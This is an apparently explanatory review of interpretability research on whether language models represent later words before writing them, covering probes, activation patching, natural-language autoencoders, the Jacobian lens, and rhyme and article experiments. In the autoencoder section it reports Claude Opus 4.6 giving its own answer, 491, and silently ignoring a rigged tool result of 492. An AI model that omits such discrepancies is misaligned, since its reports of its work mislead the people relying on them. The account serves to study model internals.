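| Hidden state in an empty prompt | 0.43 | 15% |
| Hidden state through a trained map | 0.55 | 3% |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | 17% |
| Full earlier text | 0.82 | 79% |

An empty prompt gave a similarity of 0.20. The hidden state was about as informative as five tokens of the paragraph. The trained map usually got the general subject right but almost never the details. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to read an outline of a whole reply from the end of the prompt, they also recovered the subject much better than the details.

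They also measured when the next topic becomes readable in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The reconstructions had a similarity to the coming paragraph of only 0.12 just before the blank line, rising to 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. The model seems to have represented the new topic strongly only when it was about to write about it, which suggests that the token just before a reply is a good place to look for a route.

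Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as decodable information about later text, so these results count by their definition. They acknowledge that a complex probe might infer a plan that isn't there. The text before a blank line often makes the next subject obvious, and a trained map can learn such associations. The model's continuing from a transplanted state also doesn't show that the original run depended on that state alone.

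### Turning hidden states into sentences

A probe can find only what researchers train it to look for. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a method that describes a hidden state in ordinary sentences, without a list of possible answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One receives a hidden state h and writes a description z. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the state. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

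L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

R is the model that turns the text description back into a hidden state. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate. On three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

In one test case, researchers came close to reading a model's answer before the model wrote it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it received the tool's result. Using a separate method that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to the output, the researchers found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem and influenced the reply more than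 the tool's result did.

However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a source that wasn't in the text. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often right than isolated ones. A single mention of West 4th Street in a description of the state at "You can take the" would therefore justify little more than further investigation.

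Since the describer is a language model, it may add inferences. If a state carries only "Jackson Heights" and "NYU", the describer might supply the F train from its own knowledge. Researchers can partly check for this by editing a description, turning it back into a state and observing the output. When they tried this on a rhyming couplet, the planned rhyme changed about half the time. They could measure only errors about the input text, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was "thinking".

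### Routes the model didn't choose

A model might represent other possible answers besides the one it gives. *Internal Planning in Language Models* tested this with puzzles that had two correct paths and a decoy path, with no points shared between any of them. When a model trained on next-token prediction solved a short puzzle, its hidden states from the prompt had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the correct path it hadn't chosen as with the decoy. On longer puzzles, the ratio was only 1.45. All three paths were in the prompt, so their presence there can't explain the difference. But the model might encode both correct paths because it works out which points connect to the goal, without comparing the paths as options.

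*Before the Choice* (Sion, November 2026) separates three claims: that a hidden state contains information about a possible future, that the network worked through that future, and that the information affected its choice. The experiments test only the first, using Google's Gemma 4 31B. Every puzzle described two branches, each with several points and a reward, and the model had to choose a branch. A probe then had to use the hidden state just before the answer to identify the second point on the rejected branch from six candidates. Puzzles came in pairs with the same best choice but different rejected branches, and the probe received credit only if it was right on both.

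Sion fixed the criterion for success in advance and ran the final test once. On 293 pairs, the probe's accuracy was 0.020, slightly below the 0.028 expected from random guessing. A predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no hidden states, reached 0.195. The hypothesis that the probe would beat such simple predictors clearly failed.

The probe was at least partly at fault. It represented each candidate by the fixed input vectors of its label, which didn't let it reliably identify even points that the puzzle explicitly linked to the chosen branch. When Sion used hidden states for the labels instead, accuracy on pairs rose to about 0.69. But there were only two points at that depth, one on each branch, so a probe could find the chosen one and select the other. A control that did this scored 0.818.

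Sion therefore redesigned the puzzles. The rejected branch now had two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the two puzzles in each pair swapped these outcomes. The model's choice and the hidden states for the two candidate labels were identical in both puzzles, so a probe could do better than chance only by using the state before the answer. The probe's accuracy was 0.521, compared with 0.50 for guessing, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). This result isn't comparable with the earlier 0.020, which required two correct choices among six candidates.

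The new probe identified the first point on the chosen branch among twelve candidates with an accuracy of 0.886, which makes its result for the rejected branch more informative. The model may still have represented something about the rejected branch, because the probe read one position in one model, and information might be present elsewhere or in a form it couldn't use. The 95% interval, from 0.480 to 0.557, is also consistent with a small effect. When the model read the swapped rules before the candidate labels, so that the labels' hidden states could differ too, accuracy rose to 0.703. Sion treats the redesigned experiment as exploratory and didn't run a final test, because even a test with 600 new groups of puzzles would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.02.

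The two studies also tested different kinds of alternative. For the small path-finding models, the alternative was a path just as correct as the one they gave, like the E when a model recommends the F. For Gemma, it was a worse option that the model had rejected, like taking the 7 and changing trains, so keeping track of where it led was less useful.

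## Changing the answer by changing hidden states

To test whether a model uses the station that a probe can read from its hidden states, researchers could proceed as follows with the subway question:

1. Run the model on "How can I get from Jackson Heights to NYU?" and record how probable each station is at the point where the reply names one.
2. Run it on the same question about Times Square and save the hidden states.
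3. Run the first question again, but at one layer and position replace the hidden state with the one saved from the second question.
4. Let the remaining layers and later tokens compute as usual, and record the probabilities again.

If the model uses the station, "Times Square" should become more probable. Researchers call this patching. They can also make a smaller change along a single direction d, a unit vector that they think represents a concept. Removing the concept from a state h gives h − (h·d)d, and adding more of it gives h + αd, where α sets the strength.

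As in Hanna and Ameisen's story experiment, the model may have used copies of the information at other positions even if the answer doesn't change. A change in the output can also mislead. A strong enough push towards "Times Square" might make a model write those words even in a recipe, because that direction makes them more probable. The evidence is more convincing if the intervention also changes another word that depends on the content. For example, a model that now represents Times Square as the destination should also stop recommending the F train, which doesn't stop there.

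### Finding and editing stored facts

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used patching in 2022 to look for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves facts. They gave it sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the name until the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored one hidden state at a time from the undisturbed run. Restoring a middle-layer state at the last token of the name often brought "Seattle" back. They could also make the model give a different answer, even when they reworded the sentence, by editing the weights of a single feedforward step in that region.

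In 2023 Mor Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions to trace how a fact about a subject gets from the subject's name to the end of the sentence. They found that the early layers add many facts about the subject to the state at its last token, and that attention in later layers extracts the one that fits. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, illustrates this with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). At "Jordan", the model retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago", before the text has mentioned sport. At "NYU", a model might likewise retrieve the West 4th Street station along with the university's colours and tuition fees. The station would then be in the hidden state well before the reply, but only as one of many facts about NYU.

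The layer where tracing locates a fact may not be the best place to edit it. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the strength of the tracing effect at a layer was almost unrelated to how well an edit there worked. This can happen because an edit can override a fact at many points between the name and the output. A successful edit therefore shows that a part of the network can control the answer, but not that the model normally stores the answer there.

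### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the model identifies Texas as the state and then retrieves its capital, and that it also uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers first trained a substitute for the model's feedforward steps, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, so the researchers could label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital. Together, these led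 to "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

Because the substitute reproduces the model imperfectly, Lindsey and colleagues treat such a diagram as a hypothesis. They tested it by changing groups of features in the model itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
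| Suppress the features for "capital" | The features that promote a capital's name weaken, but the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features that promote a capital's name | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This replacement is the most informative of these tests because the researchers inserted a state and the model produced its capital. Inserting a place that wasn't a U.S. state sometimes required a stronger intervention. The effects on other features are weaker evidence because the method held the layers before the intervention point fixed, which guaranteed some of the agreement with the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the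 output.

The researchers got a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even those examples explain only a small part of what the model computes. The Dallas experiment therefore shows that a model can work through a step without writing it down, but not how often models do so.

"Austin" was also the next token, so the experiment doesn't show that the model represents an answer several words before writing it. It does count against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a language model retrieves only information about sequences of tokens. The Texas features help to explain the answer, and replacing them with features for another state leads to a different capital. They therefore play the same part in this answer as Sita's belief about the F train plays in hers, even if one can also describe them as a summary of statistics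 about the word "Texas".

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a way to read and change hidden states without a substitute network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Suppose one changes a hidden state in a middle layer very slightly and measures how the last layer's states change, both at that token and at every later one. A Jacobian is a matrix that lists these responses, with an entry for the effect of each number in the first state on each number in the second. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 texts:

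J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and token t, h_final,t′ is the last layer's state at the same token or a later one, and E stands for the average. To read a state h, they multiply it by this matrix and then turn the result into token probabilities, just as the model does with its last state:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm rescales the vector, and W_U is the matrix that produces the token scores. The result is a ranked list of tokens that such a state tends to make more likely, either next or later, across many kinds of text. The logit lens is the same calculation without J_ℓ. Because the Jacobian lens also includes effects on later tokens, it could in principle show "West" at the end of the subway question even though the next token is "You".

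The readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and mainly give the next token in the last few. In the layers between, the top tokens are often words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

The lens also gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, called its lens vector. Researchers can use these vectors to swap two concepts in a hidden state. If a state contains 5 units of the "Soccer" vector and 1 unit of the "Rugby" vector (invented numbers), after the swap it contains 1 unit of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby", and everything else stays the same. The new state is h′ = h + V(c′ − c), where h is the original state, the columns of V are the two vectors, and c and c′ are the amounts before and after the swap.

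### Naming a sport

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model wrote "Soccer". When they replaced Soccer with Rugby in the hidden states at every token, it wrote "Rugby". They repeated the test across 14 categories, such as languages, countries and animals, using replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement became one of the five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

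This is partly true by construction, since the method looks for directions that make a word more likely. So the researchers also derived a vector for each concept without the lens. They took the model's hidden state just before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space component, which was the closest match they could build from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the replacement in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's small effect disappeared when they held the relevant lens coordinates fixed, so that effect had also passed through the J-space.

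The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, so the percentages compare the effects of equally large changes in different directions. They don't measure how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

The experiment also doesn't show when the model chose soccer. The colon is only one token before the answer, and the swap covered every position, so the model could have made the choice when it read the instruction to think of a sport or only at the colon.

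### Steps that never appear in the text

Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" takes two steps: identifying the animal and recalling how many legs it has. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing spider with ant in the hidden states changed the answer from "8" to "6". Gurnee and colleagues tried 50 such two-step questions and counted a swap as successful if the model's most likely answer became the one that fitted the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three Claude models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

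Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the animal swap worked only because the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", so that inserting "ant" also inserts some "6", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

The same swap can change the answers to different questions. When China replaced France, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded 40% of the time, or 53% at double strength. They failed mostly when the original concept was barely detectable with the lens before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a form that the lens vectors don't match. Swapping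 a planned rhyme also changed words earlier in the line.

For sums with several steps, the lens shows the order in which the model computes them. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers "49" without writing any intermediate steps. On a scale from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at around layer 71, and 42 about eight layers later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the computation depended on these values at the same depths. The model therefore represented 49 only a small part of one forward pass before writing it. Some answers to the subway question could form just as late, with the station appearing only when the text has reached "get off at".

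In another experiment, the model represented an answer that it wasn't about to write. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine", then "seven" at later layers, and then the rest of the word at the final layers. Without the instruction, the target answer almost never appeared. This experiment only read the hidden states, so it shows that the result could be decoded, but not that the model used it.

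An experiment with a decision task comes closer to showing that an answer exists before the reply. The model read a list of past choices between A and B that ended in A, and a statement that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch and then reply with one letter. At the period that ended the prompt, the lens showed words for repeating in the happy version and words for switching in the sad one, although both versions mentioned both strategies. Swapping the repeat and switch representations reversed the choice in each version. The model had therefore represented whether to repeat or switch before its reply began, though perhaps not the letter itself, and its answer depended on that representation.

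### Tasks that don't depend on these representations

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 worked with a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, although the model used it to produce its output in only some of them.

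Sometimes the lens doesn't show information the model is using. A model can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. While the model did this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers instead asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

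In a broader test, they removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores for judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a given passage hardly changed. Removing the vectors also lowered scores on school mathematics less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

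*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even clearer exception. In one of its tasks, a model gave an accepting response 47% of the time. Swapping only the J-space part of a hidden state left this rate at 45 to 47%, while swapping only the rest of the state reduced it to zero, as did swapping the whole state.

Gurnee and colleagues say that recalling a single fact can bypass the J-space. If a model has seen the trip from Jackson Heights to NYU many times in training, it might recall the route without using the J-space. A lens reading without "West" would then be poor evidence that the model hadn't represented the station.

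### Tests on other models

Anthropic devised the method and tested it on its own models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. It invited outside commentary, and Nanda's review includes a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen3.6-27B, a model with public weights. Swaps in the "think of an item" test had a weak effect in the expected direction. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be because his team made errors or because the model is weaker.

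On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris, so pushing the model towards a country might also have pushed it towards that country's capital. He still finds the evidence from Claude convincing, partly because the intermediate swap worked at earlier layers than the answer swap in that model.

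Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, reran a larger set of the experiments on the same Qwen model and got results close to Anthropic's:

| Test | Claude models | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item, replacement in the top five | 59–88% | 69% |
| Two-step questions | 54–70% | 52% |
| One concept across different questions | 40% | 42% |

The two-step result is better than it looks, because Qwen answered only 63% of those questions correctly without any swap. When Wang and Reid removed the direction for the concept in the question, the model lost 28% of its correct answers. As a control, they removed the direction for an unrelated word, which never changed a correct answer. Other tests failed. For example, after Qwen read lists of 20 words, fewer than one word was readable in the lens on average, whereas Anthropic had estimated a capacity of about 25.

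Wang and Reid attribute some failures to the lens itself. They argue that it measures only influence on the output, so it can't show content that isn't influencing the next token. That seems too strong, since the average includes effects on later tokens. In their tests, telling Qwen to focus on a concept raised the concept's lens score from 0.07 to 0.38. But they are right that a model could hold a station in a form that has little effect until it is needed for the reply, so the lens might miss it.

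They also studied Ouro, a small model that runs its text through the same 48 layers four times before choosing each token. Removing one concept's direction in the second round changed none of 42 correct answers, because the later rounds recomputed the concept from the context. Removing ten directions in the same round left only 6 of the 42 correct. Testing only the first change would have wrongly suggested that the second round didn't matter. Ordinary transformers don't repeat their layers, but they can also compute the same thing in more than one place, which may explain some of the failed swaps in Claude.

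A self-described beginner reports in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* that the simpler logit lens predicted upcoming tokens better than the Jacobian lens at every layer of GPT-2 small. This is a reason to check the Jacobian lens on any model before using it, but the test included no swaps and provides little evidence about much larger models.

### From one word to a route

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, and "West 4th Street" is several tokens long. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the failed swaps, since a model may represent a concept in a way that matches no single token. But part of a longer name may be enough to recognise it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) finds that the first token of a longer concept is often among the lens's top ten tokens, and that models can often complete the concept from that token and the context.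 A reading of "West" would still be ambiguous, because it could mean the station, the West Village or a direction.

Distance is another difficulty, both in the text and between layers. The lens estimates how a small change in a state affects the output, treating the effect as proportional to the change and averaging it over many texts. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse this average mathematically and find that it mostly reflects a few concepts over a short stretch of upcoming text, so a station name a dozen tokens away may be hard to detect. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens*, add that errors probably build up over the layers between a state and the output, which would make readings from early layers less accurate.

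A list of the right words could fit either the trip from Jackson Heights to NYU or the trip back, because both involve the same train and stations. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space records who does what to whom, using sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. A probe given the full hidden state at the end of the sentence identified the roles about 98% of the time in three open models. A probe given only the J-space part was right 57 to 59% of the time, slightly worse than one given a random part of the state with the same number of dimensions. So these models represented the roles, but mostly outside the part that the lens reads.

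Dawlah and colleagues' experiments with changed states are harder to interpret. A basic check, swapping "doctor" for "nurse", had almost no effect in any of the three models, including the Qwen model on which Wang and Reid's swaps often worked. The results may differ because Dawlah and colleagues changed only one layer, while Wang and Reid changed a broad band. In one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active lens directions at the person's token lowered accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%. Removing random directions did little damage, so that model seems to use the J-space for roles even though a probe can barely read them there.

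Most of the answers in these experiments were also only a word or two long. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a slightly longer answer from a model that processes images. Given a picture of a Canadian flag and a question about the country's capital, the model answered "Ottawa, Ontario". After the researchers changed the parts of its hidden states that represented the country, it answered "Athens, Attica". But once "Athens" is in the text, a model can predict "Attica" from it, so the second word doesn't show that the model had represented the region before it began its answer. A stricter test would change the representation of a word that comes late in the reply and check whether the words before it change to fit.

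## Experiments on words chosen in advance

Hanna and Ameisen include this stricter test in their definition of planning. To count as planning, a representation must cause the model to write a word that comes later than the next token, and must also shape the words leading up to it. They call the first effect forward planning and the second backward planning.

A model can plan forward without planning backward, as in "The capital of Texas is Austin". At "Texas", it may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably did nothing to produce "is".

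For the subway question, researchers could change the state at the question mark so that it represents 8th Street instead of West 4th Street. If the reply then ends at 8th Street, the model planned forward. The F train doesn't stop at 8th Street, so if the reply also recommends the R several words earlier, the model planned backward too.

A model could instead improvise, picking each word to suit the text so far and leaving the ending until it gets there. After writing "F" for whatever reason, it can wait until it has to name a station to work out where the F stops. Many of the experiments use rhyming couplets, because the last word of the second line has to both rhyme and make sense. A writer who ignores the rhyme until the last moment may find that no word does both.

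### A rabbit at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

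When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". When they also suppressed "habit" and added a "green" feature found in another poem, "green" became a likely last word. The same change at other tokens did not affect the ending.

The words before the rhyme also changed. In the original line, the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". Without the "rabbit" features, the model wrote words that fit "habit". This couplet therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. It also shows that a model can plan before settling on one word, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both candidates when the line began.

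The researchers then added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other lines fit their endings less well, such as "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the published examples for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the features may represent the animal more than the exact word.

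The 70% figure measures how well an inserted word can control a line, not how often the model plans when no word is inserted. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or their substitute network may have had no feature for the word.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the Jacobian lens. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" in the hidden states changed the ending to "morning light". The model wrote "morning" before "light", so the representation of the last word affected the word before it.

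This result comes from a single couplet. Because the swap covered every token position, it doesn't show that the state at the line break alone controlled the choice of "coming". The model could also have used a representation of "fight" that it computed just before writing "coming". Nanda's team couldn't reproduce the poetry result on Qwen3.6-27B.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

English articles provide a simpler test, because the right article depends on the sound of the next word. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes on 458 such descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the descriptions, and the researchers filtered them and rewrote some.

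Recall for an article is the share of cases needing it in which it was the model's top choice. For "a", recall was above 0.8 at every model size. For "an", it was zero in the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which always chose "a". It rose with size in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 0.8 at 14 billion.

To see what produced the correct answers, Hanna and Ameisen used a substitute network like the one for Claude. They looked for features active at "is" that represented the coming noun, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero in cases the model had got right made "an" less probable. Multiplying them by five in cases the model had got wrong made "an" much more probable, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help. Zeroing or amplifying the noun features had little effect in cases that needed "a", probably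 because the model favours "a" anyway.

This result could also arise if the vector for "accountant" happened to resemble the output vector for "an", since amplifying the "accountant" features would then directly raise the score of "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes while holding all the other features fixed, which blocked any effect that passed through them. The effects became much weaker, and amplification now hurt as often as it helped. So the "accountant" features worked largely by activating other features that favour "an".

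Hanna and Ameisen also tested sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. These sentences address the objection that "an accountant" is a single stored phrase that the model starts to write without planning. "Is 1" is much less likely to be a stored phrase, yet changing the features for the number had similar effects on the verb. The smallest models usually wrote "are" even when one dog remained. They gave the right number when the researchers supplied the verb, so they could do the subtraction, but they didn't use the result to choose the verb.

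The method worked less well in other languages. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6, and changing the few relevant features had little effect. Chinese has measure words that depend on the noun, a little like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the expected measure word 52% of the time in the largest model tested, but this test used only ten sentences.

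Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied how the sound of the coming word affects the article. They used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and worked in three steps:

1. They found a direction in the models' input vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. They fitted it on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". It also classified nearly all the exceptions correctly, such as "hour" and "university".
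2. They trained a linear map from the hidden state where the model chooses the article to the state one token later, from which the model predicts the word after the article. At the best layers, the five most likely words according to this map included the actual next word about 90% of the time.
3. They used the same map in reverse to find the direction for vowel sounds in the earlier state, and changed the state along that direction. At the best layers, this switched the article in 84 to 90% of cases.

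These small models did so much better than the small Qwen-3 models partly because Kim and Lee kept only examples in which the model had correctly predicted both the article and the next word. Their figures therefore describe how a model chooses an article when the text is predictable, not how often it chooses well. They also note that the map is a tool they added, so it doesn't identify the exact computation inside the model. A change along the sound direction could also favour "an" directly, which Hanna and Ameisen's control was meant to test for.

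The article experiments come closest to the subway question in a study by Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with one-noun answers, such as "an elephant" or "a whale". To turn one answer into the other, they calculated

s = 1.5 · (average state for "whale" questions − average state for "elephant" questions)

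and added s to the hidden state at a single token at the end of an "elephant" question. In all 23 models, this made the new noun more frequent and also shifted the article towards the one it needs. The state at the end of a question can therefore affect both the answer and the word that comes before it.

However, "an" comes only one token before the noun, and a model can choose it without having chosen the noun. "An" fits "auditor" as well as "accountant". In a reply to the subway question, "You can take an" could continue with "F train", "E train" or "R train", and would rule out only the 7.

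### Rhymes found at the end of the line

The Qwen-3 models that planned ahead when choosing an article did little planning over a whole line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line without much preparation. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line end became active. They directed attention back to the last word of the first line, and the model then retrieved that word's sound and used it to pick a rhyme.

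Amplifying those features made the larger models rhyme more than two words early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing them mostly stopped the models from rhyming. This behavior is well described as improvisation with a cue to rhyme near the end of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested for planning directly. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyming sound and amplified those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they had planned forward, with the sound features influencing a word many tokens later. The words in between changed too. To find out whether those words led up to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the changed one, and had the models finish each under the same intervention. The models produced the new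 rhyme about equally often with both, so there was little sign that they had also planned backward by choosing earlier words to fit the rhyme.

A few couplets contained signs of planning over a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "in the night". Amplifying this feature in an unrelated children's story changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". But even in that model, only about 10% of such attempts produced a coherent sentence that contained the intended word and had adapted to it.

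Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The model's next line was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They call a feature a planning feature if it favours a particular later word and if subtracting it early on changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later word. No feature met these conditions. The features that favoured "habit" mattered only at the last step, when features for the sound of "grab it" combined with others for compulsion, as in "had to grab". So one model can improvise a sensible rhyme for a line where another plans it.

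The same small model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks it could solve and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, but couldn't clearly classify the other 36. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma, eight tokens before the "1" itself. When the researchers subtracted that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never specified what to sort by. This looks like backward planning, because the comma was there to make room for the "1".

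Their test can also mistake other influences for a plan. In a task to find the nth tetrahedral number, they traced the supposed plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. The state at "find" can't reflect the later words, which say what the program has to find, so a feature there may affect the formula but can't be a plan for it.

### Where models keep the rhyme

Claude represented the planned word at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for a similar representation in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the line break. They compared the probes' accuracy at the line break with their accuracy one token later, at the start of the second line.

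In the largest model of each family, the line break was clearly the better place to probe for the rhyme. The advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.38 in the largest, but in the Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters it was too small to distinguish from zero. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the rhyme result can't be explained by all states encoding tokens that far ahead.

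Ma and Rui then used patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They ran two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied a hidden state from the second run into the first. If the model used that state, its next line should now rhyme with "fear". After one successful patch, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of lines that took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the states at all layers of one position.

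| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time, the effect at the line break peaked at 0.63, at layer 33. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.78, because it rests on five pairs of first lines. The effect of changing the last word's state had fallen sharply around layer 30, which suggests that the model had by then copied the sound to the line break. Five attention heads did most of the copying.

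In all the other models, the rhyme could be decoded at the line break, but the models did not causally use it there. They kept attending to the last word of the first line while writing the second. This is compatible with improvisation. Changing the state at "fright" is much like changing the word itself, so any model that can rhyme should then produce a different rhyme, whether it picks one at the start of the second line or at the end.

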